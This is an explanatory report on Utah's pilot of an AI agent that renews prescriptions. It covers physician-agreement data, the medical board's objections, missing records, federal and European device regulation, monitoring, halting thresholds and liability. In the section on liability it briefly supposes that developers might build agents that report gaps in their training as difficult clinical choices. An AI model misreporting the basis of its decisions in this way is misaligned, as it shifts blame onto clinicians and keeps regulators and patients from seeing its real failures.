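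Legion's agent has to stop and refer the patient if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Legion's targets are for physicians to agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine).

An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass the test on 250 requests about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the next test, where it would average 30 disagreements. But in that phase the prescriptions go out before physicians review them, so patients would already have the drugs when physicians found the problem.

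The AI office says a company that misses a benchmark can't move to the next phase. Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no threshold for it, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company had earned a reduction in review.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, but also gives a figure of 97%.

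The 91% and 97% figures can both be right because they measure different things. The first physician approved 91% of the renewals. If that physician wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and 97% is the share that at least one of them considered appropriate.

Fierce Healthcare gives the results as percentages and says the sample was small. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

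| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician approved it | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician approved it | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician approved it | 22 |
| AI didn't recommend renewal, and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI didn't recommend renewal, and the physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that the published rates for clinical referrals (69% and 31%) apply to every request the AI didn't recommend. If they do, the AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of all requests.

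The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had held back. That review could raise the rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 3% of them, both physicians would have approved 635 of the AI's 720 recommendations, or 88%.

However, the 91% may understate how well the system performed. The second physician approved about two thirds of the renewals that the first had held back, so physicians themselves disagreed on many of these cases. The data don't show which physician was right, because nobody has reported what happened to these patients.

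The severity of the disagreements is more informative than their number. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months Doctronic had classed the reported disagreements as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". The lack of reported serious incidents is also reassuring, but a physician was approving every prescription, so it is evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

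If the AI performed equally well in phase two, then for every 1,000 requests, pharmacies would receive 65 renewals that the first physician would have held back. Most would probably do no harm. A physician who reviewed them a day later could still stop some, but patients would already have received others.

The pilot also has to show that it helps people. At three months, the AI office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard that patients liked being able to use the service at any hour and in several languages.

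### The medical board's demand for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical look, and objected that they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote in May to support them.

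The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the usual standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI office could cancel the pilot at any time. It also objected to the letter itself, because Utah law allows the board to send such recommendations only from a public meeting.

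The state's main reason is a fair defence of phase one, but not of phases two and three, when renewals will reach pharmacies before a physician has seen them. The board's medical objection applies most strongly to those phases, so the state will need a different answer before it reduces review.

The state has since given the board a larger role. A working group of board members now meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

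KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in two large health systems as outside evaluators. Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings.

### When early reviews can justify fewer later ones

One argument for reducing review is that it saves physicians' time. Suppose a renewal agent handles 10,000 requests a month and a physician needs two minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, while reviewing 5% would take about 17. An Intermountain executive expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW, and patients in rural Utah already have trouble finding a doctor.

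Supporters also point to an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of this problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals won't help those patients or people who stop because of side effects. The number of deaths that renewal agents could prevent is therefore unknown and probably much smaller than 125,000.

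Even if the benefits are real, the argument for reducing review needs four premises:

1. Later cases will resemble the ones physicians reviewed.
2. The reviewers judge the AI independently.
3. Physicians have reviewed enough cases of each kind.
4. A physician who reviews a case can see whether it is harmful.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found many referrals too cautious. That would help some patients but would also change the agent that physicians had been testing.

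Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version approved 70 of the 87 that physicians thought the old version had referred unnecessarily, but also 19 of the 193 that they thought it was right to refer. If the new version still approved the 22 that neither physician would have approved, doubtful renewals would rise from 22 to 41. These numbers are invented, but they show why reviews of the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

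Doctronic has at least some reason to reduce referrals, because each one takes a physician's time and the company charged only $4 per renewal when it launched. This holds even if, as the AI office says, a company gains nothing under the office's agreements by referring fewer patients.

The mix of patients will also change. Early users of a new AI service may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones, and the AI office acknowledges that it doesn't know how they differ. Later requests will include more people who have renewed several times since a doctor last examined them. The limit on repeat renewals reduces this risk, but physicians can't learn much about a patient's third renewal by reviewing the first.

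The five-month results came from Doctronic's own physicians, who had an interest in the programme's success. They also had a reason to be careful, because every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most useful if outside physicians interviewed a sample of patients and made their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

Even an error-free run of 250 renewals is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, as explained earlier, so requiring 250 in each group is an improvement on requiring 250 overall.

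But the groups may still be too broad. In the signed agreement, one class contains apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin. If 200 of its 250 renewals were for aspirin and 20 for apixaban, a record with no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 14% for apixaban. The class for inflammation and pain includes cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious harm with long-term use.

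Repeat patients further weaken the evidence, and Pavelle said many return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If a woman renews three blood-pressure drugs and forgets to mention a kidney problem, her group's total rises by three prescriptions, but all three renewals share the same mistake. If 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients, the upper limit for mistakes of this kind would be about 3%. The original agreement counted patients, and the state could require a minimum number of both patients and prescriptions.

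Random sampling in phase three would make rare drugs even harder to check. Suppose apixaban makes up 100 of the 10,000 renewals in a month and four of those 100 are wrong. A 5% sample would include one of the wrong renewals about every five months, by which time about 20 patients would have been affected. With the same 500 reviews a month, physicians could check all 100 apixaban renewals and 400 others.

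**Visible harm.** The results so far provide little evidence about whether harm would be visible. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate, based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't know his kidneys were failing, neither the AI nor the physician would learn it from the interview, and they would agree on the wrong decision.

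Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who falls ill two months after a renewal may never connect the two. To detect such harm from long-term drugs, the company would need to contact a sample of patients after the drugs have had time to cause it.

### Test results the AI can't see

Critics of the pilot have objected that Doctronic doesn't have full access to patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, diagnoses or a doctor's notes. A drug may still appear active there after a hospital has told the patient to stop taking it.

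The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) accepts that a patient's full medical record would allow better decisions. A recent kidney test could change the decision on metformin, a diabetes drug. A new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for someone taking an antidepressant, and pregnancy makes several common drugs unsafe.

The man renewing lisinopril has a simpler problem, which is that the AI can't measure his blood pressure. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the reading, but the agreement doesn't require it.

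The AI office replies that ordinary renewals often happen with no more information. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. Utah pharmacists can already provide emergency refills of non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the amount last supplied.

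These comparisons show that requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing services, but not that those services are safe. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, while a renewal agent could supply the same patient repeatedly. The office concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist who knows the patient may have information that a text conversation can't provide.

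The memorandum considers three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| Require records | Retrieve the patient's record, or hold a free video or phone appointment, before the AI can renew |
| Encourage records | Recommend one of these to the patient, and ask for a reason if the patient declines |
| No change | Continue without a new condition |

The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records but not requiring it. It worried that a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. That concern seems overstated, because people without records could still qualify by taking a free appointment. The requirement would exclude only those who refused or couldn't manage one, and nobody knows how many people that would be.

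The office also argued that full records would add little safety because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. This is hard to accept because, in its own proposals for riskier drugs, the office wanted patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel to have current test results on file before a renewal. It also wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the balance of salts in the blood. The signed list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set with blood tests.

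The proposals are sensible. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would ask about unusual bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and a physician would see the patient after about 90 days and then twice a year. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician after 60 days and then every three months.

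These visits would catch some problems the AI's questions miss. They would also reduce the savings from automation, which is a reason to question whether such drugs belong on the list.

Physicians in the pilot could measure how much the missing records matter. For patients who agree to share their records, a physician could first decide using only the AI's information, then read the full record and decide again. If the full record changed one decision in 1,000, and none of the changes involved serious harm, encouraging patients to share their records might be enough. If the full record changed one decision in 20, the high agreement between physicians and the AI would mostly show that both were missing the same facts.

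## Authorisation, monitoring and liability

Utah can set aside its own rules for a renewal agent, but it can't waive federal law, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could treat the same software as a medical device. Which authority regulates the agent affects what the developer has to prove before release, who hears about harm afterwards, and how easily an injured patient can get compensation.

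### When software is a medical device in the United States

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can then require evidence before it goes on sale. Insulin controllers, defibrillators and the Pixel Watch's loss-of-pulse detector all went through FDA review.

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition. A program qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

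- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- Its recommendations go to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the program.

A program that warns a doctor about two interacting drugs and shows the evidence can meet all four. An app that tells a patient which medicine to take fails the third. A sepsis alarm may fail the fourth if the doctor can't see what raised the score or has no time to check it.

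*Clinical Decision Support Software*, which FDA revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The previous version treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More programs can therefore reach doctors without FDA review. The main remaining safeguard is the doctor's own review, which is weak if doctors in practice behave like the physicians and pharmacists who followed wrong advice in trials of automation bias.

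LaRocco and colleagues read the revision as leaving autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and report that the agency has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

Under Doctronic's proposal to Utah, its agent checks for side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. These are clinical judgements, so the agent does more than the administration of a health facility, such as billing, for which US law exempts software. Doctronic might argue otherwise, because its proposal describes refills as "repetitive administrative tasks".

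While a physician approves every renewal, the company can make a better argument, that the program only advises a professional. It can no longer argue this once renewals go out before a physician sees them. The agent's position under federal law could therefore change when Utah starts its second phase, even if the software stays the same.

### Plans for later software changes

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device may have to submit a new application to FDA. In 2022, Congress created an alternative for software that changes often, called the predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For AI devices, FDA asks that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

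Suppose a pharmacy chain redesigns its labels, and a renewal agent starts asking for more photographs because it can't read the new labels. A plan could let the developer retrain the label reader on the new design and release it only if it misreads the strength on no more than one label in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 test photographs without an error. The plan would also cover how the developer tells users about the update and how it restores the old version if errors rise. Adding apixaban to a list of blood-pressure drugs would fall outside the plan, because it would bring in different patients and more serious risks.

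Language-model agents are harder to plan for. A developer that rents its model from another company can't describe in advance what the supplier will change. It can keep using one version until the next has passed its tests, but the supplier may withdraw the old version before the tests are finished.

The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Doctronic has no equivalent plan. The proposal promises "continuous improvement", which includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. But the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to get a new model approved or to repeat the early physician reviews after introducing it.

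### Federal device law and state control of medicine

FDA regulates medical products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. According to the news agency AP, Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine and wouldn't say whether they had asked FDA for permission. On this view, renewing a prescription is a doctor's task, so a state can decide who or what may do it.

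The argument is weaker than it looks. Federal law protects a practitioner's freedom to use a legally marketed device on a patient as they think best, but that protection covers the practitioner's decision and assumes the device is already lawfully on sale. An act can also fall under both medical practice law and device law, as resuscitating a patient with a defibrillator does.

Utah's agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its pilots do not interfere with FDA's authority.

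FDA hasn't ruled on whether renewal agents need authorisation either. A spokesperson told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety at the centre of its decisions. AP describes FDA's approach under the current administration as hands-off. A later administration could decide that Doctronic needed authorisation all along, and patients who depend on the service could lose it at short notice.

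Besides device law, another federal obstacle is the requirement that a prescription come from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. Utah addresses this by putting a physician's name on every renewal. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would instead let an AI system qualify as a prescriber.

The bill's full title sets two conditions: authorisation by the state involved, and authorisation, clearance or approval by the FDA. LaRocco and colleagues describe the two conditions as alternatives, but the title joins them with "and". The difference matters because a company that needed only one could choose whichever authority asked for less evidence.

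More states are acting on their own. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls Utah's pilot a significant departure from the usual state controls on medicine. AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

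Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, points out that a patient on a blood thinner may have developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Adam Meier, who works on health policy at Cicero, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping this work, but that doesn't answer Smith's concern.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is not opposed to AI prescribing, but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. He thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the programme started. National standards would probably delay some useful services, but they would also spare each state from discovering the same errors for itself.

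### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law sorts products by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and class III if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The law names automated external defibrillators and closed-loop systems as examples of class III devices. An outside organisation has to assess any product in class IIa or above. An agent that renewed apixaban prescriptions would probably be class IIb or III, because a wrong renewal could lead to a fatal bleed.

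The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's own list, which includes classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for ambulances and triaging emergency patients. The use of the Copenhagen program that listened for cardiac arrests would be on that list even if the program were not a medical device.

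A consumer chatbot is harder to classify because its status depends on its intended purpose. A company that says its product is not meant for diagnosis may avoid both sets of rules, even though people still ask the chatbot whether to call an ambulance.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review reports that an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A triage program that is also a medical device seems to fall under both dates, so its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier one. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

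A separate European Commission proposal, published in December 2025, would go further by moving medical devices to a group of products to which most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly.

In Europe, as in the United States, approval of a product is separate from permission to do the job, so even a fully certified agent might not be allowed to renew prescriptions. Each country decides who may prescribe, and EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as something issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

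Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

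The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so reviewing renewals afterwards might be enough for vitamin D but not for apixaban. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, so a developer would do better to test overseers with planted errors.

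The safe state requirement also needs some thought, because stopping a renewal agent, like stopping an insulin controller, has its own risks. Patients will run out of tablets unless physicians take over the agent's queue.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under device rules from 2002, which put many programs in the lowest risk class. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, and stricter post-market monitoring duties for devices took effect in Great Britain. UK law still reserves prescribing for specified professions, so a renewal agent like Utah's would need either a change in the law or a professional to authorise each supply.

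### Signals to watch after release

Tests before release can't find every error, so somebody has to look for signs of harm in use. No single signal is both quick and reliable:

| Signal | What a change could mean | Innocent explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reports | The agent is injuring people | Many patients never connect an illness with a renewal |
| Escalation rate | A fall may mean that the agent is missing problems | An update may have removed needless referrals |
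| Drift in inputs | Patients, drugs or records differ from those in the tests | The agent may still cope well |
| Early refills | Patients are taking too much, or somebody is selling the drug | A patient lost the bottle or is about to travel |
| Hospital visits | Patients are getting sicker after renewals | People who use the agent may have been sicker to begin with |

Input drift is a change over time in the data the system receives. For example, the share of requests with no recent pharmacy record might rise from 5% to 20% because a database link has failed. Monitoring software can detect this the same day, before anyone becomes ill.

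Early refill requests are easy to interpret when they come long before the supply should run out. If a patient has a 90-day supply and asks for more after 50 days, she has used the tablets at 1.8 times the prescribed rate. She may have misread the label or be taking two supplies of the same drug. The agent should ask her why before it renews the prescription.

Hospital visits measure harm to patients more directly than other signals but take much longer to interpret. Suppose two in every 1,000 patients on a blood thinner normally go to hospital with a serious bleed within three months, and the agent raises this to three. A study would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Hospital data can confirm a problem that other signals suggest, but few programmes are large enough to rely on them for an early warning.

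Harm from a wrong renewal can take months to appear. Patients taking sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug on Utah's list, need blood tests because it can damage the kidneys and raise potassium. Suppose an agent renews it for 90 days on 1 March for a woman who has missed her test. Her potassium rises slowly, and in late May she collapses with a disturbed heart rhythm. The hospital records her collapse as a complication of heart failure. The March report on the agent listed the renewal as successful. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, it has dealt with nearly 30,000 more since that renewal.

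Some harms take even longer to appear. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups on other problems. If an easy renewal leads a patient to skip a visit at which a doctor would have found a tumour, a count of drug reactions will not include the missed diagnosis.

Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, its rates of agreement with physicians, complaints and a random sample of cases. The contract doesn't list early refills or hospital visits, but the state can ask for any other relevant information, so it could request both without a new contract.

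Someone also has to check the reports. The Utah office says it verifies key figures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on a local investigation, reports that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's results, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians had disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. An outside reviewer should examine those cases first, although they don't show that anyone was harmed.

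### A halting threshold

A halting threshold is a result that stops a system, or returns it to full human review, without debate about whether the problem is serious enough. People should choose it in advance, because a company about to lose revenue will find reasons to wait for more data.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians review a random 500 afterwards. The state accepts an error rate of 1%, counting only errors that could matter to the patient. At that rate the sample would contain five errors on average, and sometimes seven or eight by chance. The state decides to halt the agent if reviewers find 11 or more:

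| True error rate | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of halting that month | Wrong renewals that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | About 1% | 100 |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | About 14% | 150 |
| 3% | 15 | About 88% | 300 |

The rule rarely stops an acceptable agent and usually stops a bad one within a month, but it is slow to catch a small deterioration. At an error rate of 1.5%, it would take about seven months on average to stop the agent, during which patients would get around 350 more wrong renewals than the state had agreed to accept. A second rule could halt the agent if 42 errors were counted over six months. This would catch an error rate of 1.5% about 70% of the time, with about a 2% chance of stopping an agent that was still at 1%.

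Neither rule is suitable for errors that could kill. One confirmed case of such an error should be enough to stop renewals of the drug involved while physicians investigate.

The calculation also needs a large programme. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, or fewer than 70 a month. In the third phase of Utah's plan, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals, or between three and seven a month at that volume. If 3% of renewals were wrong, a sample of seven would usually contain no errors. Until the programme grows, the state should require a minimum number of reviews instead of a percentage, and at fewer than 70 renewals a month, physicians might as well review all of them.

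Halting also requires spare staff. A company that has kept only enough physicians to review 500 renewals a month can't immediately return to reviewing all 10,000, so its patients may run out of medicine. Anyone who approves a reduction in review should therefore ask how the company would reverse it.

### Who can stop the system

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the state has "absolute authority" to change or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the company misses safety benchmarks. The agreement also lets either the AI office or Doctronic end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The medical board can only advise, so the state could refuse its request for a suspension. A pharmacist can refuse or refer an individual prescription renewal but can't stop Doctronic from issuing more.

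These powers are better suited to ending a programme than to responding urgently to a dangerous fault. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to stop renewing prescriptions while it writes the plan.

The Utah office describes stricter rules for its newer pilots in which AI starts treatment. Companies must report a critical failure or severe injury within 24 hours, and the system then returns automatically to full physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement requires it to report harm it becomes aware of, but sets no such deadline and includes no automatic pause. This difference is hard to justify, because a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can do far more damage than an acne cream.

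Patients still have the tablets the agent authorised before it was stopped. If a faulty update ran for ten days before anyone noticed, thousands of patients could have a wrong supply at home. The developer needs to be able to list every patient the faulty version dealt with, and somebody has to phone them, starting with those on the most dangerous drugs.

### What incident databases miss

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and FDA publishes the reports in a searchable public database called MAUDE. FDA warns that the reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that their number can't be used to calculate how often a device causes harm. A widely used device may have more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

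Incident reporting works best when a fault is visible. If an infusion pump cracks, a nurse can see the damage and report the model. AI errors are often harder to see. When a sepsis alarm fails to sound, nobody files a report because the patient just seems to have got worse. A doctor who ignores poor advice from an AI system may not think of it as an incident, although the next doctor may follow the same advice.

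Reports may also lack the details an investigator needs. An AI program can change several times a year, so a report that gives only the product's name doesn't show which version was at fault. Some errors show up only across many cases. If a program misses sepsis twice as often in one group of patients as in another, each missed case looks like bad luck until somebody compares the groups.

Renewal agents have a more basic reporting gap. Manufacturers' duty to report to FDA applies to medical devices, but Doctronic treats its agent as part of medical practice and reports to Utah instead. Other states might not learn of an error until it has harmed their own patients.

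Europe will have a similar division. Makers of medical devices report serious incidents under device law, usually within 15 days, or 10 days if someone dies. The AI Act will create a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI. To avoid duplicate reports, that duty will cover only breaches of fundamental rights when the AI is a medical device. A regulator looking for a pattern across emergency-call software and hospital triage devices may have to search two sets of records.

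### Who is liable for one wrong renewal

An 81-year-old man takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. Since his last prescription, a hospital test has shown that his kidneys are working less well, which at his age means he should take half the dose. The agent has no access to the result and renews the old dose. By then, Utah has moved to having physicians review renewals only after they are issued, so no physician checks this one beforehand. Six weeks later, he has a serious bleed.

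When a physician makes this mistake, the patient knows whom to pursue. There is a named doctor with a licence, a board that can discipline the doctor and an insurer that can pay. Jaiswal and colleagues, whose article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* Nonalgorithmic summarises, contrast this with automated renewal, where responsibility is spread across five parties:

| Party | Argument that it is responsible | Argument that it is not |
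|---|---|---|
| Developer | It designed an agent that renews apixaban without a kidney test | Doctors also renew drugs without recent tests |
| Physician | The prescription carries a physician's name | The physician never saw this case |
| State | It allowed the programme to go ahead | It only waived enforcement of certain rules |
| Pharmacy | The label showed that an AI had authorised the renewal | The order looked valid, and the pharmacist couldn't see the test |
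| Patient | He didn't mention the new test result | He didn't know that it affected his dose |

**The developer**, Doctronic, is the obvious party to sue, and the agreement preserves every legal remedy an injured person has against it. The man could argue that the company was negligent or that its software was a defective product, although US courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

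Doctronic's terms of service make it harder for a patient to bring a claim. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that the terms disclaimed liability for the system. Jaiswal and colleagues later found that the terms denied any physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, not a court, decides the dispute. Denying the relationship matters because a malpractice claim normally depends on one.

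The Utah office says companies in its programme can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. A liability cap and an arbitration clause may not count as a broad disclaimer, so the office and the critics could both be right. Patients would still have a right to compensation, but it would be hard to exercise. Arbitration can also keep the public, including later patients, from learning about a pattern of harm.

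**The physician's position** depends on the phase. A physician who approved the renewal beforehand could face an ordinary malpractice claim. In later phases, the physician whose name is on the prescription may know nothing about it. HealthDay reports that prescriptions in Utah's acne pilot will also carry a clinician's name although no person writes them.

The Utah office says that the named physician is accountable for every order and that licensing standards still apply. But under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider solely for being the named prescriber, as long as the provider has no direct contact with the patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that the state made a similar promise to the developer. The man could still sue the physician, but a complaint to the licensing authority would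 probably fail.

The state is unlikely to pay. US states usually have broad immunity for decisions about licences and permits, and Doctronic has agreed to cover any losses its work causes the two state agencies. The agreement also states that it is not an endorsement of the product.

The pharmacy and the patient have smaller roles in this case. If the same pharmacy had also been supplying the man with a drug that interacts with apixaban, the claim against the pharmacist would be much stronger.

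Utah law divides damages by each party's share of the fault. Suppose a court puts the man's losses at $500,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to Doctronic, 20% to a physician and 20% to the man himself. He could collect up to $300,000 from Doctronic and $100,000 from the physician, and neither would have to pay the other's share. When more parties share the fault, he has to pursue more of them for smaller amounts.

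### Insurance

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. The Utah office says every company must either have insurance that covers AI or pay claims from its own money. Neither this requirement nor the limit on disclaimers appears in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 or in the office's list of later changes to it.

Regulators should ask how much cover a company has for many injuries with the same cause, as well as whether it has cover at all. A doctor's mistakes usually harm one patient at a time, whereas a faulty update can harm many in a week. If 20 patients each had a valid claim for $500,000, a policy that paid at most $3 million a year would leave $7 million of the $10 million total uncovered. A young company that insured itself might go bankrupt before it had paid every patient.

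### Developer or clinician

The argument for making the developer pay is that it controls the agent. The developer decides what data the agent sees, when it refers a case and how much testing it gets before an update. The developer can also correct an error for every patient at once, and it earns money from each renewal. A clinician whose name is on thousands of renewals has none of this control. LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians could be held responsible for actions they had no real means of checking.

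The argument for making the clinician liable is that medicine already has a working system for holding doctors to account, with licences, boards, insurers and a long history of court decisions. Personal liability also gives a reviewer a reason to read carefully. If physicians carried no risk, a company could pay them to approve prescription renewals as fast as possible.

That reason applies only when the physician can read the case. Making the physician liable for a renewal that no person has seen won't prevent the error, and will only discourage careful physicians from agreeing to be named on renewals. The developer should therefore carry most of the liability for renewals issued without prior review, and the physician should share it for cases he or she examined with enough time and information to find the mistake.

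LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility more finely, according to why the agent was uncertain. If several treatments were reasonable and a clinician chose one, responsibility belongs more naturally with the clinician. If the agent failed to detect that a patient was unlike those in its training data, it belongs more naturally with the developer. The principle is sensible, but developers would have an incentive to build agents that report gaps in their training as difficult clinical choices, so someone independent would have to check those reports.

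European law is shifting more liability to developers. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and makes a defect easier to prove when the technology is very complex.

The Utah patient's case may also depend on evidence. He would need to show what the agent asked, what he answered and which records it had. According to Doctronic's proposal, the system logs every decision point and makes the log available for review. But the agreement releases the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, so he may have to begin legal action before he can find out whether the evidence supports a claim.
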